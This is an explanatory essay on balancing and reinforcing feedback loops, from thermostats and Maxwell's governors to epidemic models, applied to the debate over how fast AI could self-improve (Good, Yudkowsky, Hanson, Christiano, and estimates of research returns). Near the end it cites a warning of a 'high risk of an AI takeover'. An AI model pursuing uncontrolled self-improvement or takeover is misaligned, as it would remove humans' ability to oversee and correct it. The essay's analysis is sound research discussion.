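# Balancing feedback loops and the dispute over AI takeoff

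## What a balancing feedback loop is

A balancing feedback loop, which engineers call negative feedback, is a circle of cause and effect that opposes change in whatever it acts on. A reinforcing feedback loop, which they call positive feedback, amplifies change. Much of the argument over how fast artificial intelligence might improve once AI systems do AI research is about which kind of loop will be stronger.

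A household thermostat is the usual example of a balancing loop. When the room falls below the set temperature, the thermostat switches on the furnace, which counteracts the drop, and switches it off once the room is warm enough. In a savings account, by contrast, growth leads to more growth, because the interest is added to the balance and earns interest itself. An account holding £1,000 at 5% interest earns £50 in the first year and £52.50 in the second, and the balance doubles in about 14 years without another deposit.

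The heat in the room and the money in the account are stocks, meaning accumulated quantities that one could measure at an instant. A flow is the rate at which a stock fills or drains, such as heat per hour or pounds per year. Feedback exists only when the level of the stock affects its own flow. If someone pays in £50 every year whatever the balance, the stock grows without a feedback loop.

"Negative" here means opposing change. It doesn't mean harmful. Negative feedback keeps body temperature steady, and positive feedback drives epidemics.

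### Two equations

Write S for the stock, G for the goal and T for the adjustment time, which sets how quickly the loop closes a gap. The simplest balancing loop is then

dS/dt = (G − S)/T

The left side is the rate at which the stock changes. Suppose the room is at 10°C, the dial is set to 18°C and T is one hour. The room warms at 8 degrees per hour at first, then more slowly as the gap narrows. The gap is 2.9 degrees after one hour, 1.1 after two and 0.4 after three. The stock keeps approaching its goal but never passes it.

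The simplest reinforcing loop is

dS/dt = gS

where g is the growth rate. This is exponential growth. The doubling time is about 0.69/g, and it is the same whether the stock is large or small.

Most real stocks are part of several loops at once. The systems analyst Donella Meadows points out in *Thinking in Systems* (2008) that even the heated room has two, because heat leaking outdoors forms a second balancing loop that draws the room towards the outside temperature. The room therefore settles slightly below the thermostat setting. If it is 10°C outside and the leak has an adjustment time of eight hours, the two equations together give a resting temperature of 17.1°C, where the furnace supplies as much heat as escapes.

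### From steam governors to system dynamics

James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the same kind of shortfall for steam engines long before. His *On Governors* (1868) analyzes devices that hold a machine's speed steady. When the braking force is proportional to the excess over normal speed, his equation of motion has the goal-seeking form above, plus a term for any imbalance between driving power and resistance. A lasting increase in power therefore leaves the machine running permanently a little fast. Maxwell called such devices moderators. He reserved the name governor for devices that keep increasing the correction as long as any gap remains, and so bring the speed back exactly to normal.

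Maxwell's larger contribution was a theory of stability. A disturbance can die away or grow, either smoothly or in oscillations. Maxwell derived the conditions under which it dies away for simple governors, and admitted that he could not fully do so for complicated ones. He also reported that a stronger correction is not always better. Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable power, and when he increased the power far enough, the governor began to dance and the main shaft began to jerk.

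Seventy-five years later, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow applied the idea to living things. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), they argued that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, by which they meant control by the margin of error between an object's position and its goal. A hand reaching for a glass and a target-seeking torpedo both fit this description. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to predict the paths of enemy aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between an object and its goal.

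In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) then named the field after the Greek word for steersman and described thermostats, ships' steering engines and the human nervous system with one theory of control. He chose the name partly to honour Maxwell's paper on governors, since "governor" comes from the same Greek word.

Jay Forrester of MIT applied feedback theory to organisations. He had worked on servomechanisms (machines that correct their own position by feedback) and on early digital computers. *Jay Wright Forrester* (Lane and Sterman, 2011) describes how he combined feedback theory with computer simulation to study social systems. In *Fons et origo*, Lane (2022) judges Forrester's *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) to be the founding publication of system dynamics. The loops in that book run through people's decisions about hiring, ordering and production. In its news release on the book, MIT (1961)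 highlighted charts of production, inventory, sales and cash rising and falling like a roller coaster.

Meadows trained under Forrester, and her book made his method accessible to readers without a mathematical background. A central question in the book is what happens when a reinforcing loop and a balancing loop act on the same stock, which the thermostat example hardly addresses.

### How dominance passes from one loop to another

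Meadows defines one loop as dominating another when it has the stronger effect on the system's behaviour at the time. Her first example is world population in 2007, with 21 births and 9 deaths a year per thousand people. Births dominate, and at those rates the population more than doubles within 60 years. If deaths rose to 30 per thousand, the population would shrink.

In that example, dominance changes only if something outside the model changes the rates, but in many systems growth itself changes which loop dominates. *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* (Richardson, 1997) describes a simple epidemic in which sick people infect susceptible people and nobody recovers. The number of new infections per week is a constant times the number of sick people times the number of susceptible people. More sick people cause more infections, which is the reinforcing loop. More infections leave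 fewer people to infect, which is the balancing loop. Nobody set a goal for this balancing loop; it arises because the supply of susceptible people runs out.

In a town of 1,000 with 10 people sick at the start and a constant of 0.0005, the number of sick people, S, follows the logistic equation, dS/dt = 0.5 × S × (1 − S/1,000). The strength of each loop is its effect on weekly infections. One more sick person adds 0.0005 infections a week for every susceptible person in town, and one fewer susceptible person removes 0.0005 for every sick person.

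| Week | Sick | New infections per week | Strength of reinforcing loop | Strength of balancing loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 69 | 32 | 0.465 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 355 | 115 | 0.322 | 0.178 |
| 9.2 | 500 | 125 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 12 | 803 | 79 | 0.099 | 0.401 |
| 16 | 968 | 16 | 0.016 | 0.484 |
| 20 | 996 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.498 |

The balancing loop becomes dominant a little after week 9, when half the town is sick. From then on infections slow down, but the other half of the town still falls ill. Pure exponential growth at the same initial rate would have produced 74 cases by week 4, compared with 69 here, so someone counting cases at that point could hardly tell whether a ceiling existed, let alone where it was. By week 12, the exponential forecast is about 4,000 cases, though the town has only 1,000 people.

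Meadows holds that every growing physical system has at least one balancing loop that will eventually limit its growth, because nothing physical grows forever in a finite environment. That seems right, but it leaves open how far growth goes in a particular case before the balancing loop takes over.

### Reading the sign of a loop

System dynamicists often draw feedback loops as words joined by arrows. An arrow is a reversal if an increase at its tail, considered separately from the rest of the loop, produces a decrease at its head. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of reversals and reinforcing if it has an even number, including zero, because two reversals cancel.

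In the thermostat loop, a warmer room means a smaller gap below the dial setting, which is one reversal. A larger gap means more heat from the furnace, and more heat means a warmer room, so there are no other reversals and the loop is balancing. Soil erosion has two reversals, because erosion reduces vegetation and vegetation reduces erosion. A hillside that loses vegetation therefore erodes more and loses still more vegetation, so the loop is reinforcing, or "positive".

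Richardson had already pointed out in 1986 that a popular way of labelling the arrows is flawed. Many diagrams mark each arrow S if the effect moves in the same direction as the cause and O if it moves in the opposite direction. The arrow from new infections to the number of sick people would get an S. But between week 9 and week 12, new infections fall from 125 a week to 79 while the number of sick people rises from 500 to 803. The label is false because new infections are a flow into a stock, and they add to the stock even while the flow is shrinking. Every complete loop contains a stock, so labelling a loop this way produces at least one such mistake.

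Richardson prefers to replace the letters with plus and minus signs, read as "adds to" and "subtracts from" wherever a flow meets a stock. The letters also work if they are defined relative to what would otherwise have happened, though he thinks this hides the difference between stocks and flows. *The Systems Thinker*, a magazine that had helped to popularise the letters, later published an article, *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, that recommended the signs instead.

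Even when the signs in a diagram are correct, they don't show how strong each loop is. In the epidemic, each loop keeps its sign for all twenty weeks, while the curve goes from near-exponential to almost flat. A diagram can show that a balancing loop exists, but numbers are needed to work out when it will matter.

### What delays do

In the goal-seeking equation, the stock cannot overshoot its goal, because the correction at each moment depends on the gap at that moment. If the correction instead depends on the gap at a time d earlier, it continues after the stock reaches its goal, and the stock overshoots. The correction back is delayed in the same way, so it also lasts too long.

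The effect of the delay depends on the ratio of the delay d to the adjustment time T. Below about 0.37, the stock settles smoothly. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it overshoots and swings around the goal, each swing smaller than the last. Above 1.57, the swings grow, and the loop makes the system unstable instead of stabilising it. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this last case to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills.

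Meadows gives the example of a car dealer who keeps enough cars on the lot for ten days of sales. She averages sales over five days before reacting, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order, and waits five days for delivery. Sales then rise by 10% and stay there. Stock on the lot falls while she makes sure the rise is real, and falls further while she waits for deliveries. She orders more, the accumulated orders arrive together, and she has too many cars. She then cuts back too far, and the cycle starts again.

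Her natural response is to react faster, but averaging over two days instead of five makes the swings slightly worse, and making up shortfalls over two days instead of three makes them much worse. Slowing down and spreading the adjustment over six days calms the system. The likely reason, based on the equation, is that a shorter adjustment time raises the ratio of d to T when the delivery delay is fixed.

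### Strength, breaking points and leverage

A balancing loop can have the right goal and no troublesome delay, and still fail because it is too weak. In *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), Meadows insists that one has to judge a balancing loop's strength against the impact it has to correct. A thermostat that works well on a winter day fails if someone opens all the windows. Traditional controls on fishing, though no weaker than before, stopped working when radar and drift nets let a few boats empty the sea.

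Every balancing loop has a breaking point, beyond which other loops pull the stock away from its goal faster than the balancing loop can pull it back. Meadows simulates a leaky house on a freezing night. The furnace runs at full power, but the room gets colder because heat leaks out faster than the furnace can replace it. The room warms again only when the weather turns milder.

The essay also ranks the places where a small change can shift a whole system, with lower numbers meaning more leverage. Balancing loops are at place 7 and reinforcing loops at place 6. In the longer list in Meadows's 2008 book, which *Leverage Points* summarises, they are at 8 and 7. Both lists put reinforcing loops ahead because slowing one is usually more effective than strengthening the balancing loops against it. Meadows compares this to easing off the accelerator instead of asking for better brakes. The epidemic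 example supports her in one respect, since halving the infection constant moves the crossover from week 9.2 to week 18.4 and gives every slower response, from quarantine to vaccination, twice as long to work. However, the ranking began as a list she wrote on a flip chart during a meeting on trade, and she warned readers against using it as a recipe. It is the judgement of an experienced modeller, and particular systems may be exceptions.

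### The question about AI

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and people disagree about how fast and how smoothly that would happen. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to make better AI, whether or not progress speeds up as a result. AI capability is the stock, and research progress is the flow into it. Better AI does more of the research, which is a reinforcing loop. The statistician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" is the case in which that loop dominates for a long time. Balancing loops may oppose it, including diminishing returns if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Almost nobody thinks growth could continue without limit. The dispute is over which loop dominates at around human level, how far capability rises before dominance shifts, and whether the growth rate g stays constant until then or rises as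 AI gets better at research.

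## The arguments of Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good made his argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

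In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) fills in a step that Good skipped. If people designed the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can design a better machine than people can, and so improve on itself. But this doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and an explosion requires the improvements to add up to a large gain.

Each gain in intelligence might be smaller than the last. Chalmers imagines a 10% increase that yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, yet the total compounded gain never reaches 22%. Each generation helps to design the next, which is a reinforcing loop, but it also uses up the easiest improvements, which is a balancing loop. Good's missing premise is that the first effect outweighs the second. If the two cancel exactly, every gain is the same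 percentage as the last and growth is merely exponential.

Chalmers's version of the premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. It could fail because returns diminish, because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't necessarily better designers. Whether it holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, since a measure that satisfies the thesis will almost certainly have a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, that doesn't. Anyone who says that returns diminish therefore has to specify what they are measuring.

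### Yudkowsky's case for an abrupt takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the missing premise probably holds by a wide margin. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of 1 December 2008, he argued that when a process that can develop other processes is applied to itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for explosive self-improvement. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

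Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) explains the reasoning with bonds. If the owner spends the interest, the bonds pay the same amount every year, but if the owner uses it to buy more bonds, the interest compounds, so that dy/dt = my. Yudkowsky argues that human brains have so far stayed roughly constant while they improved technology, and that the result has been roughly exponential. An AI that rewrote its own cognitive algorithms would also be improving its ability to make improvements, and it would be odd if progress still followed the same curve. He argues that progress should either peter out or explode, since a gradual takeoff would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns".

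One commenter objected that m can take any value and that no line separates slow from fast. That is correct for the bond equation, since capability doubles in 14 years at m = 0.05 a year, in seven weeks at m = 5, and at every speed in between for other values. A dividing line appears only if the percentage gain changes from round to round. The table extends Chalmers's example, with a first gain of 10% and later gains that shrink or grow by a fixed factor. The entries are multiples of the starting capability.

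| Size of each gain relative to the last | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 460 | 17,000 |
| 100% | 2.6 | 14,000 | none |
| 101% | 2.7 | 6.3 million | none |

Yudkowsky has a point over 100 rounds, because steady exponential growth requires exactly 100%, and a deviation of one percentage point changes the result by a factor of 30 or more. His point doesn't hold over 10 rounds, where the last three rows are almost the same. If a round takes a year, a fairly wide range of laws gives a decade of gradual progress, but if it takes a day, the growth in all three rows is abrupt by human standards.

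Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a gradual takeoff when he admitted that nobody could calculate the curve. Yudkowsky compared the problem to the asteroid Apophis. Predicting its exact path is much harder than estimating the size of the small region, or keyhole, it would have to pass through to hit Earth. He argued that human timescales are likewise a small part of all possible timescales, so an AI's progress will probably miss them. The commenter replied that humans would do all the early work and supply the parts, which ties the process to human timescales at the start. That seems to me the better argument for the early stages, though it weakens as AI takes over more of the work.

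### The first nuclear reactor

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the threshold between stalling and growing with the reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. Whether the reaction keeps growing depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. Each time the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then steadied, because k was still below 1. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

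The growth was slow because 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, from the breakdown of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which fission releases at once, gave a k of only 0.9946 on their own, so the reaction depended on the delayed ones. With a prompt k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. These figures imply that a reactor of this kind grows slowly only when k is between 1 and about 1.006. Fermi could aim for that narrow range because he understood the physics and had a control rod to adjust the reaction. Yudkowsky worries that nobody understands AI nearly as well, and that someone who kept adding uranium bricks, expecting the graph to continue as before, would have had no warning of the faster growth.

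Yudkowsky stresses that he doesn't intend an argument by analogy. But the example separates the gain per trip around a loop from the time the trip takes, and both matter for AI. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the time around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Yudkowsky's counterpart to a prompt reaction is an AI that rewrites its own software or rents more computers, neither of which requires waiting for a new chip factory.

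### His evidence that returns are large

The opposite case, which Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle, assumes that performance grows only with the logarithm of the work invested. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work yield 6 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 6 raises the yield by only about 0.000003, so improvement effectively stops.

He offers human evolution as evidence against this. Natural selection didn't need ten times as long for each improvement to our ancestors' brains. Their brains also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though the human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing returns, better mental algorithms should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Humans are also bad at many simple mental tasks, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers in their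 heads, so there is probably a lot of room for intelligence above the human level.

This is decent evidence against a universal logarithmic law but weaker evidence about AI research, since Yudkowsky says the difficulty curves for evolution and engineering are almost certainly different. He also concedes that brain size gives almost no quantitative information about returns.

### Hanson's economy-wide loop

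Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agrees that reinforcing loops drive progress, but disagrees about where they run. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their 2008 posts on the question. Hanson begins with tools that help improve other tools, sometimes in a circle. He writes that such "storms" of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

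Hanson then imagines UberTool, a company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools until it can dominate most industries, and he asks whether anyone would invest in it. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

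In Hanson's view, an AI project resembles a firm in an economy. It depends on other people's improvements, and its own improvements leak to competitors. He thinks such leaks explain why farming and industry produced less dominant winners than the origin of life, where one form of life seems to have eliminated all others.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never fed back strongly enough into the team that made them, whereas an AI could produce an improved version of its own mind. A comparison he made later helps explain the disagreement. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, partly because China could easily import existing knowledge. Chimpanzees never caught up with humans in that way, because human genes didn't spread to them. The question is whether AI projects exchange improvements, as countries do, or keep them to themselves, as species do. Yudkowsky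 leans towards the second view, but he admits that open-source chess programs progressed faster by sharing, and that this moved him significantly towards taking Hanson's picture seriously.

The Engelbart example is only one case, and his team had no machine that could do its research. It is reasonable evidence that good tools alone don't let a small group progress faster than the rest of the world, but it can't show what happens once the tools can do the research themselves.

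Hanson still expects rapid growth. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he lists animal brains, humans, farming and industry as transitions to faster growth, and estimates that after the next one the economy would double every week to month. His article *Economics of the Singularity*, from the same year, also argues from past growth. His preferred mechanism was software emulation of scanned human brains, which would let an economy turn computers directly into skilled workers. Yudkowsky objected that running extra copies is a less valuable use of computing power than running faster, larger or better-designed minds. Hanson answered that leaving those factors out of a model doesn't mean he considers them negligible.

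They also disagreed about method. Hanson distrusts new abstractions that nobody has tested on familiar cases, and prefers to extrapolate from measured history. Yudkowsky thinks historical growth curves depend on human brains staying the same, so they stop being a guide when minds improve. He adds that everyone who argues from history picks a different history: the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, Hanson chose farming and industry, and one online critic chose prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true.

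### What Christiano means by slow

Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, which makes Hanson's particular scenario less likely. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

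Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. Yudkowsky puts the recent world economy's doubling time at fifteen years, which is growth of less than 5% a year. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy would therefore grow faster than it ever has.

It would also be compatible with a reinforcing loop that keeps getting stronger. Suppose successive doublings take eight years, four, two, one and so on. This sequence easily passes Christiano's test, yet mathematically output becomes infinite 16 years after the first doubling begins. Christiano expects growth to accelerate too, but he disputes that it will jump, with little warning, from ordinary rates to a doubling within a year.

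Christiano's main reason for expecting a slow takeoff is that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably have built one that is slightly worse and still very valuable. Many people will be competing to profit from such systems, so the economy should already be changing quickly when the more powerful one arrives. A slow takeoff in this sense means that AI has larger effects sooner.

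The obvious counterexample is the leap from chimpanzees to humans, which *Hard Takeoff* treats as light evidence for a threshold in general intelligence. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it could leave easy improvements unused for a long time. AI developers want useful ability at every stage, so they are less likely to overlook such improvements. I find this fairly convincing for abilities that people can sell, but less so for the ability to do AI research inside a laboratory, which could improve a lot before it shows up in world output.

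Christiano doesn't assume that a continuous takeoff would be safe. According to Forbes Australia, he warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

### Three questions in one dispute

The debates conflate which loop dominates, where it runs and whether growth is smooth, but an answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. In Hanson's economy that doubles every month, reinforcement is overwhelming, yet no single project is in charge. Growth can also be smooth and very fast, as in the series where each doubling takes half as long as the one before, or uneven and weak, as when a long stall follows a single breakthrough.

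Yudkowsky points out that very large returns would favour a single winner whatever else is true. If a trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, no rival would happen to find it in those five seconds. If doublings took months, there would be time for leaks and imitation. His expectation of a local takeoff therefore depends mostly on his estimate of the returns, and someone who expects smaller returns has much less reason to expect one.

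The industry falls between the two extremes. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026) describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the money to build the next ones. This oligopoly is far more concentrated than Hanson's community of tool builders, but each laboratory still depends on outside capital and customer revenue.

### Whether a limit would come in time

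The fact that a reinforcing loop has a limit is weak evidence about takeoff unless we also know where the limit is. Sceptics often argue that every such loop meets a limit, as epidemics do and as Hanson's storms of improvement usually do. In the table above, gains that shrink by 1% each round eventually level off, but only at 17,000 times the starting capability. A limit that high would make little difference to anyone living through the first hundred rounds.

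A limit would prevent superintelligence only if it lay close to human ability. Chalmers doesn't find it very plausible that humans are at or near a maximum, or that our capacity to create intelligence runs out at exactly our own level. He also thinks it unlikely that human processing is close to what physics allows. Yudkowsky adds that an intelligent system would try to get around obstacles, whereas uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out. That helps against a shortage of computers or a badly organised laboratory, but intelligence can't remove a limit set by mathematics or physics.

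Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a better sceptical argument by identifying the balancing loop. He proposed a "complexity brake", in which further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence. The passage that Lambert quotes supports this with the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900 and has fallen since. Patent counts are a poor measure of progress because they give a trivial invention and a transistor equal weight. They also come from a period in which researchers' brains stayed the same, so even a real decline would show only that discovery gets harder. It would not show whether AI researchers could multiply or improve fast enough to compensate.

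Lambert accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but says that an explosion needs a closed, self-amplifying loop that keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects losses at several points. Agents are good at optimising a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Thousands of similar agents produce similar ideas, and a researcher who can direct three or four of them well will struggle to find useful work for three hundred. People will also keep arguing over who gets the computers. He calls the result lossy self-improvement and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

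The limit on parallel work is the easiest to quantify. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job can't be split up, no number of workers can finish the job more than ten times faster. But a tenfold speed-up of AI research would still be enormous, and the remaining tenth could shrink if better models learn to do it. Lambert doubts they will soon, because he thinks the best researchers are distinguished by their intuition and their ability to manage complexity. His case depends on those skills staying scarce as models improve, and on further advances getting harder more quickly than AI adds research effort.

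## Whether diminishing returns outweigh AI's help to AI research

Economists who study innovation have an equation for comparing how quickly advances get harder with how quickly research effort grows, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, meaning how much AI capability a fixed amount of computing hardware yields, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the returns to added effort. If it is 1, twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast. If it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate g:

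g = E^λ / A^β

Software quality grows faster with more research effort and more slowly as past progress accumulates. When β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves its growth rate unless effort rises to compensate.

### While people do the research

Suppose that people do all the research and their total effort grows at a steady rate n. The growth rate of software quality then changes according to

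d(log g)/dt = λn − βg

The left side is the proportional change in g per unit of time. g falls when progress is fast, because researchers use up the easy ideas quickly, and rises when progress is slow, because hiring outpaces the growing difficulty. This balancing loop pulls g towards (λ/β)n. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If effort doubles every year and r is 1.4, software quality ends up doubling 1.4 times a year, however fast it was growing at the start.

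In human research, any positive β leads to steady exponential growth, and its value affects only how fast that growth is. Yudkowsky's claim that gradual progress needs exactly the right law of diminishing returns therefore fails for human research.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and that E is proportional to A. This is a natural assumption if better software lets each AI run on less computing power, since doubling efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. It is less obvious if better software instead makes each AI more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that such gains are equivalent to adding researchers, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

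The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a working day. At that rate, the AI agents could do the work of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that an AI with expert research skills would cost no more to run than current models.

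With E proportional to A, the equation for the growth rate becomes

d(log g)/dt = (λ − β)g

The reinforcing loop dominates and progress speeds up if λ exceeds β, or equivalently if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls. So the fine-tuning argument applies after all once AI does all the research, because nothing pulls the growth rate back to a steady value.

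In their worked example, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of software progress. After nine doublings and about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

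The table compares this with a case where r = 0.7, obtained by lowering λ to 0.71, and with a human staff of fixed size that gets no help from AI. All entries are in months.

| Doubling of software quality | Fixed human staff | AI, r = 0.7 | AI, r = 1 | AI, r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 9.1 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Third | 18 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Fifth | 74 | 10.4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
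| Ninth | 1,218 | 24.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| All nine together | 2,400 | 108 | 40.5 | 17 |

A reinforcing loop too weak to make progress accelerate can still make it much faster than it would otherwise be. When r is below 1, growth slows, but it can continue for a long time. With r = 0.7, software quality rises eightfold in the first 17 months and 512-fold in nine years. The fixed human staff would need two centuries for the same 512-fold gain.

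If r is barely above 1, progress accelerates slowly. At 1.05, software quality would have to double about 66 times before progress became ten times faster, and progress would probably hit some limit first. At 1.39, the equation soon gives an impossible result, with infinitely many doublings in less than two months after the ninth. Chan and colleagues accept that this cannot happen. Researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, hardware has a top speed, and r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

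### What history says about r

In 2023, Tom Davidson, now a researcher at Forethought, published an early formal model of AI takeoff. The model was "compute-centric", or built around the computing power available for AI. Daniel Eth and Davidson then considered software alone in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Their estimates of β from past software progress are positive, as in work on other industries, so software progress slows down unless research effort grows. Progress can therefore accelerate only if AI adds research effort quickly enough.

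Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made the estimates behind the worked example in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central values of r for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. The 17-month figure comes from averaging the central estimates of λ and β, so it is subject to all of this uncertainty.

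Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true r could be lower. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, and some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. An estimate of r that credits such gains entirely to researchers is too high for a world where computing power stops growing.

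The averaged λ of 1.40 may be a symptom of this. Taken literally, it means that doubling the effort makes improvements arrive 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate some work. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, r would be 0.99. The same data determine both λ and β, so it isn't legitimate to change only one, but the example shows how little it would take for r to cross the threshold.

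There are also reasons why r could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for AI agents. More capable researchers may be worth more than a larger number of mediocre ones, in which case effort would grow faster than A. The usual measure of effort is also crude. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields if the field is defined too narrowly and includes irrelevant people if it is defined too broadly.

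The evidence modestly favours an r above 1. But economists have tested the equation mostly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, under conditions quite unlike those of the growth it is supposed to predict.

### How strong the loop is today

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so r alone can't show which loop dominates at present. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, handle partial automation with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it. If capabilities respond steadily to better software, AI progress accelerates with human labour and hardware held fixed when

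r × (elasticity of research effort to AI capability) × (elasticity of AI capability to software quality) > 1

Under full automation with E proportional to A, the last two elasticities multiply to 1, so the condition is still that r exceeds 1. Today much of the effort comes from people and from computers running experiments, and better software alone doesn't increase the supply of either. If the last two elasticities multiply to a half, r has to exceed 2.

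Cunningham and colleagues point out that one can measure r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort, as long as the balancing loop holds progress at its steady pace. Effort here includes computing power as well as labour. The estimates of software progress they collect differ widely. For the main stage of training, they range from 1.5 times a year at small scale to 3 times a year, and one estimate for the whole process is 10 times a year. If research effort triples every year, roughly in line with the growth in staff and chips, the lowest estimate gives an r of about 0.4 and the highest gives 2.1.

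Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, that compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, short of the 4 times required. The loop would have to be about 1.6 times as strong as it has been to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has been rising lately, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

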